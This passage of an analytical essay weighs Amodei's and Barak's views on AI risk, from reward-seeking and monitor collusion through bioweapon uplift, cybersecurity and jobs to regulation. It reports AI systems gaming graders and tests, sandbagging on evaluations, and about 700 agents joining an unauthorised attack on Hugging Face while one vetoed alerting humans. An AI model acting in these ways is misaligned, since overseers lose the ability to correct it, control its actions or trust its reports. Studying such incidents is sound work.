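These experiments measure how well agents share resources, not whether they would stop a dangerous agent. A coordinator does better partly because it sees everyone's information and decides for everyone. Davidson and colleagues, who fear that a small group could use AI to seize power, would have reason to worry about that arrangement if it controlled something more important than a clinic's calendar. Paliskara and colleagues found that a team lead helped greatly with the computing budget, but note that agents meeting in an uncontrolled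 setting may have no lead.

### An aim that every copy might share

Barak's argument would be weaker if copies with different jobs shared an underlying aim, such as getting high scores from the grader that scores their work during training. As long as the grader rewards proper work, ordinary tests cannot distinguish this aim from the aim of doing the job properly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.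 They left the grader's preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might have recognised a test.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow such preferences more, even on minor points of style. A separate model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

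The o3 versions were not the finished product, and safety training might have changed the result. On 4 December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same method did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This suggests that RLVR does not always make models seek reward, but one failed replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result.

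The finding also doesn't show that copies will collude. A monitor that optimizes for a high score will report sabotage if it predicts that the grader rewards accurate reports. If it predicts that the grader rewards reports of no problems, it may approve almost anything. Every other monitor with the same training may do the same, so the copies could fail together without colluding.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 1,000 rounds of training. If it divides them evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind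 can earn reward in 100 rounds. With 500 kinds of task, the same trick can earn reward in only two. In both cases, working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in all 1,000 rounds.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

If this is right, companies that train on a wide range of tasks could end up with models that have similar faults, even if the companies never copy one another's methods. A competitor's model used as a monitor would not have the faults specific to the weights of the company's own model, but it might still share that model's tendency to please graders. This would support Amodei's doubt about relying on a balance of power between AI systems.

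### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated during a security test, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who thought the agents were trying to get the test's scorer to accept answers obtained by cheating.

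Barak published his essay on 13 July, weeks before those findings came out. The agents' aim fits his claim fairly well, because they were trying to succeed at the test and had no apparent goal unrelated to it. Their cooperation fits less well, because some gave up their own chance of success to help the group, even though OpenAI had set them to work independently. That goes beyond a single agent breaking rules to finish its task.

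The agents also did little to restrain one another. Axios reports that many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. When one agent proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea and the first obeyed. So one agent could stop another from taking a particular step while both went along with the attack.

But the incident doesn't test Barak's main claim, which is about monitors with a different task and separate instructions. These agents had the same task and could all benefit from the same cheat, so their behavior doesn't show whether such a monitor would have reported the others or joined them.

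Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. One would expect this if shared training methods produce shared faults, though companies may also have made similar mistakes in setting up their tests.

The investigators had so many records that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Nothing suggests that the agents reading the records were covering for the ones under investigation, but if they all missed the same evidence, adding more of them would not have helped find it.

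## Whether attackers, defenders or owners of computing power gain most

Misuse and power concentration both depend on what people want to do with obedient AI, but power concentration takes far more of it. One copy of a model might be enough to guide a terrorist through making a weapon, while running an army or a secret police would take a great many. A terrorist therefore gains most when anyone can use a capable model, whereas a would-be dictator gains most from controlling the chips needed to run so many copies.

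### Why ability and motive have rarely met

Amodei argues that killing many people takes both the ability and the wish to do it, and that few people have had both. A disturbed loner can shoot people in a school but can't release a plague. Someone who could release one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose.

There have been exceptions. The mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have organised the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks that doing so was beyond even their abilities. He fears that AI could talk an average person through the whole process over weeks or months, as technical support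 does with a customer's computer problem.

An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose that 100 people in a large country want to kill on this scale, and one in 10,000 such people has both the skill and the patience to succeed. The expected number of capable attackers is then 0.01. If AI supplies the skill, they need only the patience. The expected number rises to 5 if one in 20 is patient enough, but only to 0.1 if one in 1,000 is.

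Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is partly that a biological attack takes patience. Most people who might want to carry one out are disturbed and may not be able to manage months of careful work. Such an attack could also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He accepts these points but calls them "very flimsy protection", because the hijackers of 11 September 2001 spent a long time preparing and the motive has to arise only once. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk across millions of users over a few years.

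Police records could help settle how much the need for patience prevents such attacks. AI would add less danger than Amodei expects if most people who planned them gave up from boredom or fear, and more if they gave up because they didn't know what to do next.

### How much AI helps novices

AI makes novices much better at biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little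 difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Results from real laboratories are much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

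So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the group with AI did somewhat better, but the pilot had only ten participants, too few to support a conclusion.

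Amodei wrote in January that by mid-2025 AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists one trial with gains of 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. Hong and colleagues' range for laboratory work is compatible with a doubling but not a tripling.

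People disagree about why the laboratory results were so weak. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't get from text. METR (2026) points out that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so a model's high score evidently doesn't mean it can make a novice competent in the laboratory.

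The other explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial, focusing on a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having completed this step correctly, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to succeed in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had a workable plan, which raises the laboratory success rate to as much as 41 per cent. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people.

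This weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they write for SecureBio, which works to prevent such attacks. The argument still needs support from a trial with newer models.

Anthropic has become more worried about its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds large gains in information and only low, uncertain gains across the whole process of an attack.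 It adds that a model may do worse on purpose if it recognises a test.

A company that blocks dangerous questions also blocks some useful ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic made the model block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, while still barring virology and toxicology. Amodei says the filters account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and he fears that competitors will drop them to save money.

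Developers who release a model's weights can't rely on such filters, because users can remove them. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection tested in a small trial whether Beam gave novices more help with planning than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the results were not statistically significant and the trial involved no laboratory work. Such a comparison measures only what one more release adds, so if each new model is slightly more helpful than the last, every release can pass while the total danger keeps growing.

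A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts how much such results would change their estimates of risk. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of people with AI would finish the original trial, about five times the actual figure. They put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage at 0.3 per cent, and those who answered a second survey lowered this to 0.2 per cent after seeing the results. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

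These forecasts include laboratory accidents, which AI might not affect. A risk of 0.3 per cent a year comes to about 3 per cent over a decade, and 0.7 per cent a year comes to nearly 7 per cent. Either is a large risk for a disaster on that scale, and only part of it depends on the trial's result.

### Attack and defence in software

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* he argues that much software is insecure because security isn't profitable. A new feature brings in customers, while a flaw costs its maker nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update and watch their networks all night. If AI makes programming almost free, companies no longer have to choose between features and repairs, and a small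 charity can have AI agents monitor its networks around the clock. Eventually AI might prove mathematically that widely used programs have no flaws of certain kinds.

He also thinks defenders can win by having more computing power. Whichever side has the cleverer AI could predict the other's strategy and find moves the other doesn't know about. If more computing power makes AI more intelligent, and law-abiding users have most of that power, they should usually have the advantage. He accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, so the short run could be worse.

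The events that followed Claude Mythos Preview test this argument. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. In June it replaced that model with Claude Mythos 5, again for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, and released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Glasswing had already helped defenders secure critically important software.

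Any head start from having a better model was short. On 22 September, 15 weeks after Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 for general use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model matched or beat the newer Mythos 5.1 on all the cybersecurity tests reported there. Since then, the defenders' advantage has depended mainly on the safeguards on the public models. Anthropic had found no critical way around them, but a competitor could release an equally skilled model with weaker safeguards.

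Attackers' tools have improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes it as imitating the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. The July attack on Hugging Face also succeeded against a real company.

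Barak expected a difficult start, so none of this refutes him. But his case depends on defenders using AI, and a hospital that can't install an ordinary update may be slow to install an AI guard. He also hopes that securing one shared AI layer will partly replace the work of securing many different systems. This would make repairs easier, but a single flaw in that layer could expose every hospital that uses it.

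A better test would give attackers and defenders the same model and computing power, then give the defenders varying amounts of extra computing power. Outside the laboratory, researchers could record how long organisations take to fix a flaw and how long attackers take to exploit it. If the time to fix flaws falls faster than the time to exploit them, including at hospitals and town halls, Barak is probably right.

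### Why a patch spreads faster than a vaccine

A software company can send a fix to millions of connected machines within hours, at almost no cost per machine. Installing it is the slow step, and AI agents can help with that. But attackers can study the fix to find the original flaw, then attack machines that don't have the fix yet. Fast AI copies shorten the time attackers need to do this.

AI might design a vaccine in a day, but someone still has to test it, make it and inject it into each person, and extra copies of a model can't do much to speed that up. Meanwhile the disease spreads without further help from the attacker. If cases double every four days, they grow about 180-fold during a 30-day delay.

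For this reason Amodei has limited hopes for defence in biology and relies more on preventing attacks. He thinks defenders have at least some hope of keeping up in software. Barak is less sure about biology than about software. He thinks companies can't block dangerous advice for ever because open models keep improving, so refusals mainly provide time to build other defences.

Those defences work best if they are ready before an attack. Governments can watch for new diseases, stockpile protective equipment and clean the air in buildings, all of which would also help in natural pandemics. They can also require companies that make custom DNA to check what customers want it for. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. When he wrote in January, no American federal law required these companies to screen orders. If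 almost all of them refused a similar order in a future test, an attacker would need much more than good advice from a model, so a widely available model would be less dangerous.

### Who has the chips and the strongest models

A lone attacker can rent or download a model, but someone who wants the whole country of geniuses needs enough chips to run it. Even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used less than a third of the world's AI computing power in 2025. AI companies rent much of what they use from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, so the company that trains a model may not own the machines that run it. This gives the cloud providers, and the governments of the countries where the machines are, a way to stop those machines from running the model.

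Most of the capacity appears to be in the United States. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites estimates that the country has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though sources define a data centre differently. This count is only a rough guide to capacity, since one large data centre can hold more chips than hundreds of small ones. China has an advantage in energy, generating more than twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Barak.

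Anyone can download open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. If the gap were nine months, abilities that Anthropic restricted in June 2026 would be available to download by March 2027, without Anthropic's safeguards. This would considerably increase the risk of misuse, since an attacker may need only one copy. It would do less to prevent a concentration of power, because a citizen with the same weights as the government can still run only as many copies as they can pay for.

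Anthropic partly withholds its strongest tools. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one model with different safeguards, and that organisations must apply for the less restricted version. Most users therefore get the same general ability and lose mainly some uses in biology and cybersecurity. They can also pay twice the price for a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly.

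Outsiders find it harder to judge models that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on how it covers unreleased models, so the company treats them as a possible source of danger. Two figures would show whether access is becoming dangerously unequal: how far the best internal model is ahead of the best public one, and how much computing power the company reserves for its own use. Insiders would have little time to exploit a lead of a few weeks, but a lead of a year, with most of the chips reserved for internal work, would resemble the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

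### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Whoever controls the chips and the model does not necessarily decide how people may use them. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

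According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

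Both sides have a reasonable fear. An army can't safely depend on a supplier that might change how its systems behave, and secret control by a supplier is one of the routes to a coup. But if a government can punish a company for asking for limits, others have less reason to ask. OpenAI did get similar limits into its own contract with the department, so the government does not always refuse them. A contract can also change, and the government can look for another supplier.

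So far the dispute suggests that a company can refuse to serve a government but can't reliably limit what the government does. Legislation would be more durable. Amodei points out that recording everything Americans say in public would probably not violate the US Constitution, and that AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support a new law or even a constitutional amendment against such abuses. If Congress passed limits that courts could enforce in classified work, protection would no longer depend on a company's conscience or a general's promise.

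### Whether a lead in AI becomes domination

Amodei fears that the country with the best AI could dominate all the others. He thinks AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by threatening submarines and satellites, and by influencing the people who operate the weapons. He isn't sure any of this is possible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to assume it isn't.

His other reason is that a lead could grow by itself. Suppose one country is six months ahead, and its AI doubles the pace of its research while its rival's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years' progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the gap has grown from six months' progress to 18. If the rival's AI doubles its pace too, the rival remains six months behind on the calendar, though both countries now make twice as much progress each month. Theft or published research could shrink the gap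 in either case.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a better model leads to military domination. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, components, energy, engineers and supply chains, and someone has to get them to the battlefield. Alliances and public finances matter too. He thinks a lead matters only if it lasts and gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter.

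This is the weak-links argument applied to war. If a better AI designs a drone in a day but a factory needs a year to build enough of them, a rival with more factories may still win. Barak likewise attributes American success in the Second World War and the Cold War largely to economic and industrial strength. Amodei could reply that AI will improve factories and robots too, but that takes time, and the rival's AI also improves in the meantime.

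Bauschard's objection applies less to forms of domination that need few new machines. Breaking into a rival's computers or shaping its public opinion requires little industrial capacity, and a government that wants to control its own citizens already has police and telephone networks. A lead in AI might therefore give a government control at home, or a serious advantage in espionage, long before it could conquer another country.

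Bauschard also finds an inconsistency in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control yet fears that China could use it to dominate democracies. Amodei allows for both, saying that Chinese projects would risk misalignment but could dominate democracies if they avoided it. But the same uncertainty applies to an American lead, which would be of little use to the United States if it lost control of the AI.

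Amodei's view would be best supported by a demonstration that AI can defeat something a nuclear power relies on, such as its ability to hide submarines. Governments would probably keep such a result secret. Public evidence for his view would be one country's lead growing over several successive generations of models despite theft and imitation. Bauschard's view would be supported if China stayed months behind in AI but kept pace in drones and cyber defence.

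A lead could also cause a war without making anyone dominant. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This could happen even if Amodei's argument were wrong, as long as Chinese leaders believed it.

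## Whether workers and laws can adjust in time

AI could put millions of people out of work, or advance years ahead of the law, without anyone intending harm. Workers can retrain and legislatures can pass new laws, but both take time, so the danger depends on how fast AI changes compared with how fast people can respond.

### Amodei's forecast for office jobs

In May 2025, Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or by about May 2030 at the latest. He repeated the prediction in January 2026 and agreed with his critics that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

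He compares AI with the machines that transformed farming. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. At first, machines made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Even when machines do 90 per cent of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did almost everything, and by then people could move to factories and later to offices. Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, for four reasons:

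- AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. In two years, models went from barely finishing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers.
- It affects many kinds of work at once. Someone who lost a junior job in finance could once have moved to consulting or law, which need similar abilities, but AI may disrupt all three. It may also be good at whatever new jobs appear.
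- It seems to move up the ladder of ability. Anthropic's models went from mediocre programmers to very strong ones. If the same happens in other office work, the least able workers will lose their jobs first, and they may find it hardest to retrain.
- Its gaps close quickly. If a machine makes widgets but a person must load the material, the loader keeps a job. AI developers look for such gaps after every release and train the next model to fill them.

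Amodei accepts that speed alone would make the disruption painful but temporary. His case for lasting job losses depends on his other three reasons. The last of these, that AI's weaknesses are fixed quickly, is the least certain. Image models soon stopped drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers, but tests by METR and by Kirgis and colleagues found a gap in research judgement that has been harder to close.

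### The economists' replies

One reply is that employers will adopt AI slowly. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI has no economic impact "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it". Amodei agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, and says this is why his range extends to five years even though he expects powerful AI sooner. But he thinks start-ups will either help slower companies adopt AI or take their customers.

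Another reply is that jobs change more often than they vanish. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses nursing as an example. AI might record patients' vital signs and order supplies, but it can't bathe them, and the nurse may gain a new task, such as checking how well an AI sorts incoming patients by urgency. Amodei doubts that human contact will protect enough jobs. He says his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than her care providers' during a difficult pregnancy, though one family's experience is weak evidence of what most patients want.

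*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, cites a prominent study which found that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. A list of tasks that AI can do is similarly weak evidence that people will lose the jobs that include those tasks.

### How the price of computing limits wages

Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Whether this protects wages depends on how scarce computing power is.

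Suppose a bookkeeper charges $30 an hour, and AI can do the same hour's work with $2 of computing. No employer has a reason to pay the bookkeeper more than $2. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, build the same rule into their model, which gives each piece of work to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. In general:

highest possible wage = price of an hour of computing × hours of computing needed to match one hour of a person's work

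If AI becomes ten times as fast and computing still costs $2 an hour, the limit falls to 20 cents.

Now suppose that chips are scarce, and a drug company will pay $50 for the computing that could do an hour's bookkeeping. The owner of the chips won't do bookkeeping for less than $50, so the bookkeeper can charge $30 again. Even if AI is better at both jobs, people keep the bookkeeping because the computing earns more elsewhere. If owners install enough chips to serve both customers, the most a bookkeeper can charge falls again.

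Amodei objects that small costs of dealing with people could make them not worth hiring. If managing a bookkeeper costs $5 an hour and the computing for AI costs $2, an employer would choose AI even if the bookkeeper worked for free. But AI has such costs too. If checking its books costs $10 an hour, AI costs $12 in total, and the employer could spend up to that much on the bookkeeper's pay and management. This limit doesn't apply to work that AI can't do.

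### What payrolls and surveys show so far

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, after adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm. Experienced workers' employment was stable. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

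By August 2026 the gap had widened to 19 per cent, according to a revised version of the study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. If young people's employment in less exposed jobs had stayed at 100, their employment in exposed jobs would be 81, which doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young workers are unemployed. The gap grew by 3 percentage points between two versions of the study published nine months apart. At that rate it would reach 50 per cent in about 2034, four years later than Amodei forecasts, though he expects the losses to accelerate.

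Other data show little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a large US household survey to examine June to August 2026, when graduates were entering the job market. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

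These results can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in the household survey, but does not appear among the exposed jobs in the payroll records. Employers can also shrink a junior workforce without dismissing anyone, by hiring less. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer employees were leaving too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

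In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. In *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) presented this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. But Amodei's forecast covers the years to 2030, and in January he had described the present much as McCrory did. The evidence so far suggests that AI has made it harder for young people to enter some occupations but has not caused mass unemployment.

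### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published three scenarios for the American economy, without saying how likely each is. They separate knowledge workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) from all other workers. Only knowledge workers' tasks are directly exposed to AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
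| GDP in 2030 | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Workers' share of GDP (about 60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Workers' total income | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |

According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), people use AI for 4 per cent of all tasks in the modest scenario and 12 per cent in the substantial one. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year by 2030 and nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed. Knowledge workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would without AI, while everyone else earns 34 per cent more, partly because AI creates demand for work it can't do. For example, faster designs and permits could lead to more construction.

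Workers' total income (GDP times their share of it) is about $20 trillion in every scenario, so owners of capital receive most of the extra output in the first two scenarios and all of it in the extreme one.

Amodei's forecast is closest to the extreme scenario. If a third of knowledge jobs are entry-level, losing half of those would remove about 17 per cent of all knowledge jobs. The number of knowledge workers falls by about 4 per cent in the substantial scenario and 21.5 per cent in the extreme one.

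Most independent forecasts are lower. The modest scenario's effect on GDP is slightly larger than the estimate of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The substantial scenario is comparable to a 2025 forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. For the extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues had to turn to research on explosive growth and stories such as *AI 2027*. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose typical answers implied that AI would make GDP 10 per cent higher by 2030, with unemployment at around 5 per cent.

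The model leaves out robots, recessions and government responses. It also leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, and assumes that someone who moves into the other group of occupations immediately earns the full wage there. These last two simplifications make job loss look less harmful than it would be. However, some economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

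This year's labour data can't show which of the three scenarios is under way, because they barely differ until after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading. A recession during that time could hide the early signs.

Faster growth would at least make it easier to help people who lose their jobs. In June, Amodei proposed insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for employers who avoid lay-offs, and grants for training. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would tax AI companies or capital gains to pay for long-term income support. Most of these measures require legislation.

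### Thirty years of change in three years

Amodei says governments move slowly and notes that Congress can take several years to act. If technology advances at ten times its usual pace, a law that takes three years to pass will arrive after 30 years' worth of change, as if Congress had drafted a law for the internet of 1996 and passed it unchanged in 2026.

The tenfold pace is an assumption. Mowshowitz reported that METR estimated a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, which would bring six years' worth of progress in three years. If the pace doubled again each year, to four times and then eight, the three years would bring 14 years' worth.

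The European Union's AI Act shows how long a binding law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Its ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of people applied from 2 December, so legislators can move faster when a harm is narrow and easy to describe.

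The United States had no comparable federal law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

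The White House has moved faster by relying on voluntary commitments. Six AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

The next table shows how much change would occur in each of these periods if technology moved at twice or ten times its usual pace throughout.

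| Process | Time taken | At twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical three-year law | 3 years | 6 years | 30 years |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the first high-risk duties | 6.6 years | 13 years | 66 years |
| SAFE AI Act, from passage to most measures | 1.5 years | 3 years | 15 years |
| White House Accord, from signing to auditors | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |

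The quickest process is also the easiest for a company to abandon. But governments can pass large binding laws quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, the United States enacted more than $2 trillion in relief about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

The arithmetic also overstates the problem if a law doesn't need constant rewriting. Existing liability law applies to new technology, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's view that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from being sued. But courts usually act only after someone has been harmed, which is little use against a catastrophe. A legislature could instead set a goal and let an agency update the details.

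Slow rules can also delay benefits. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expects AI to overload that process with candidates. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity in place of some animal tests.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

The other way to close the gap is to slow AI down. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it, from pacing, which adjusts the speed to what institutions can handle. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. Amodei partly answers this in his essays of September and November 2026.

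In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Without such checks, competitors could not trust one another to slow down. He wanted companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The plan also includes seeking agreements with authoritarian states.

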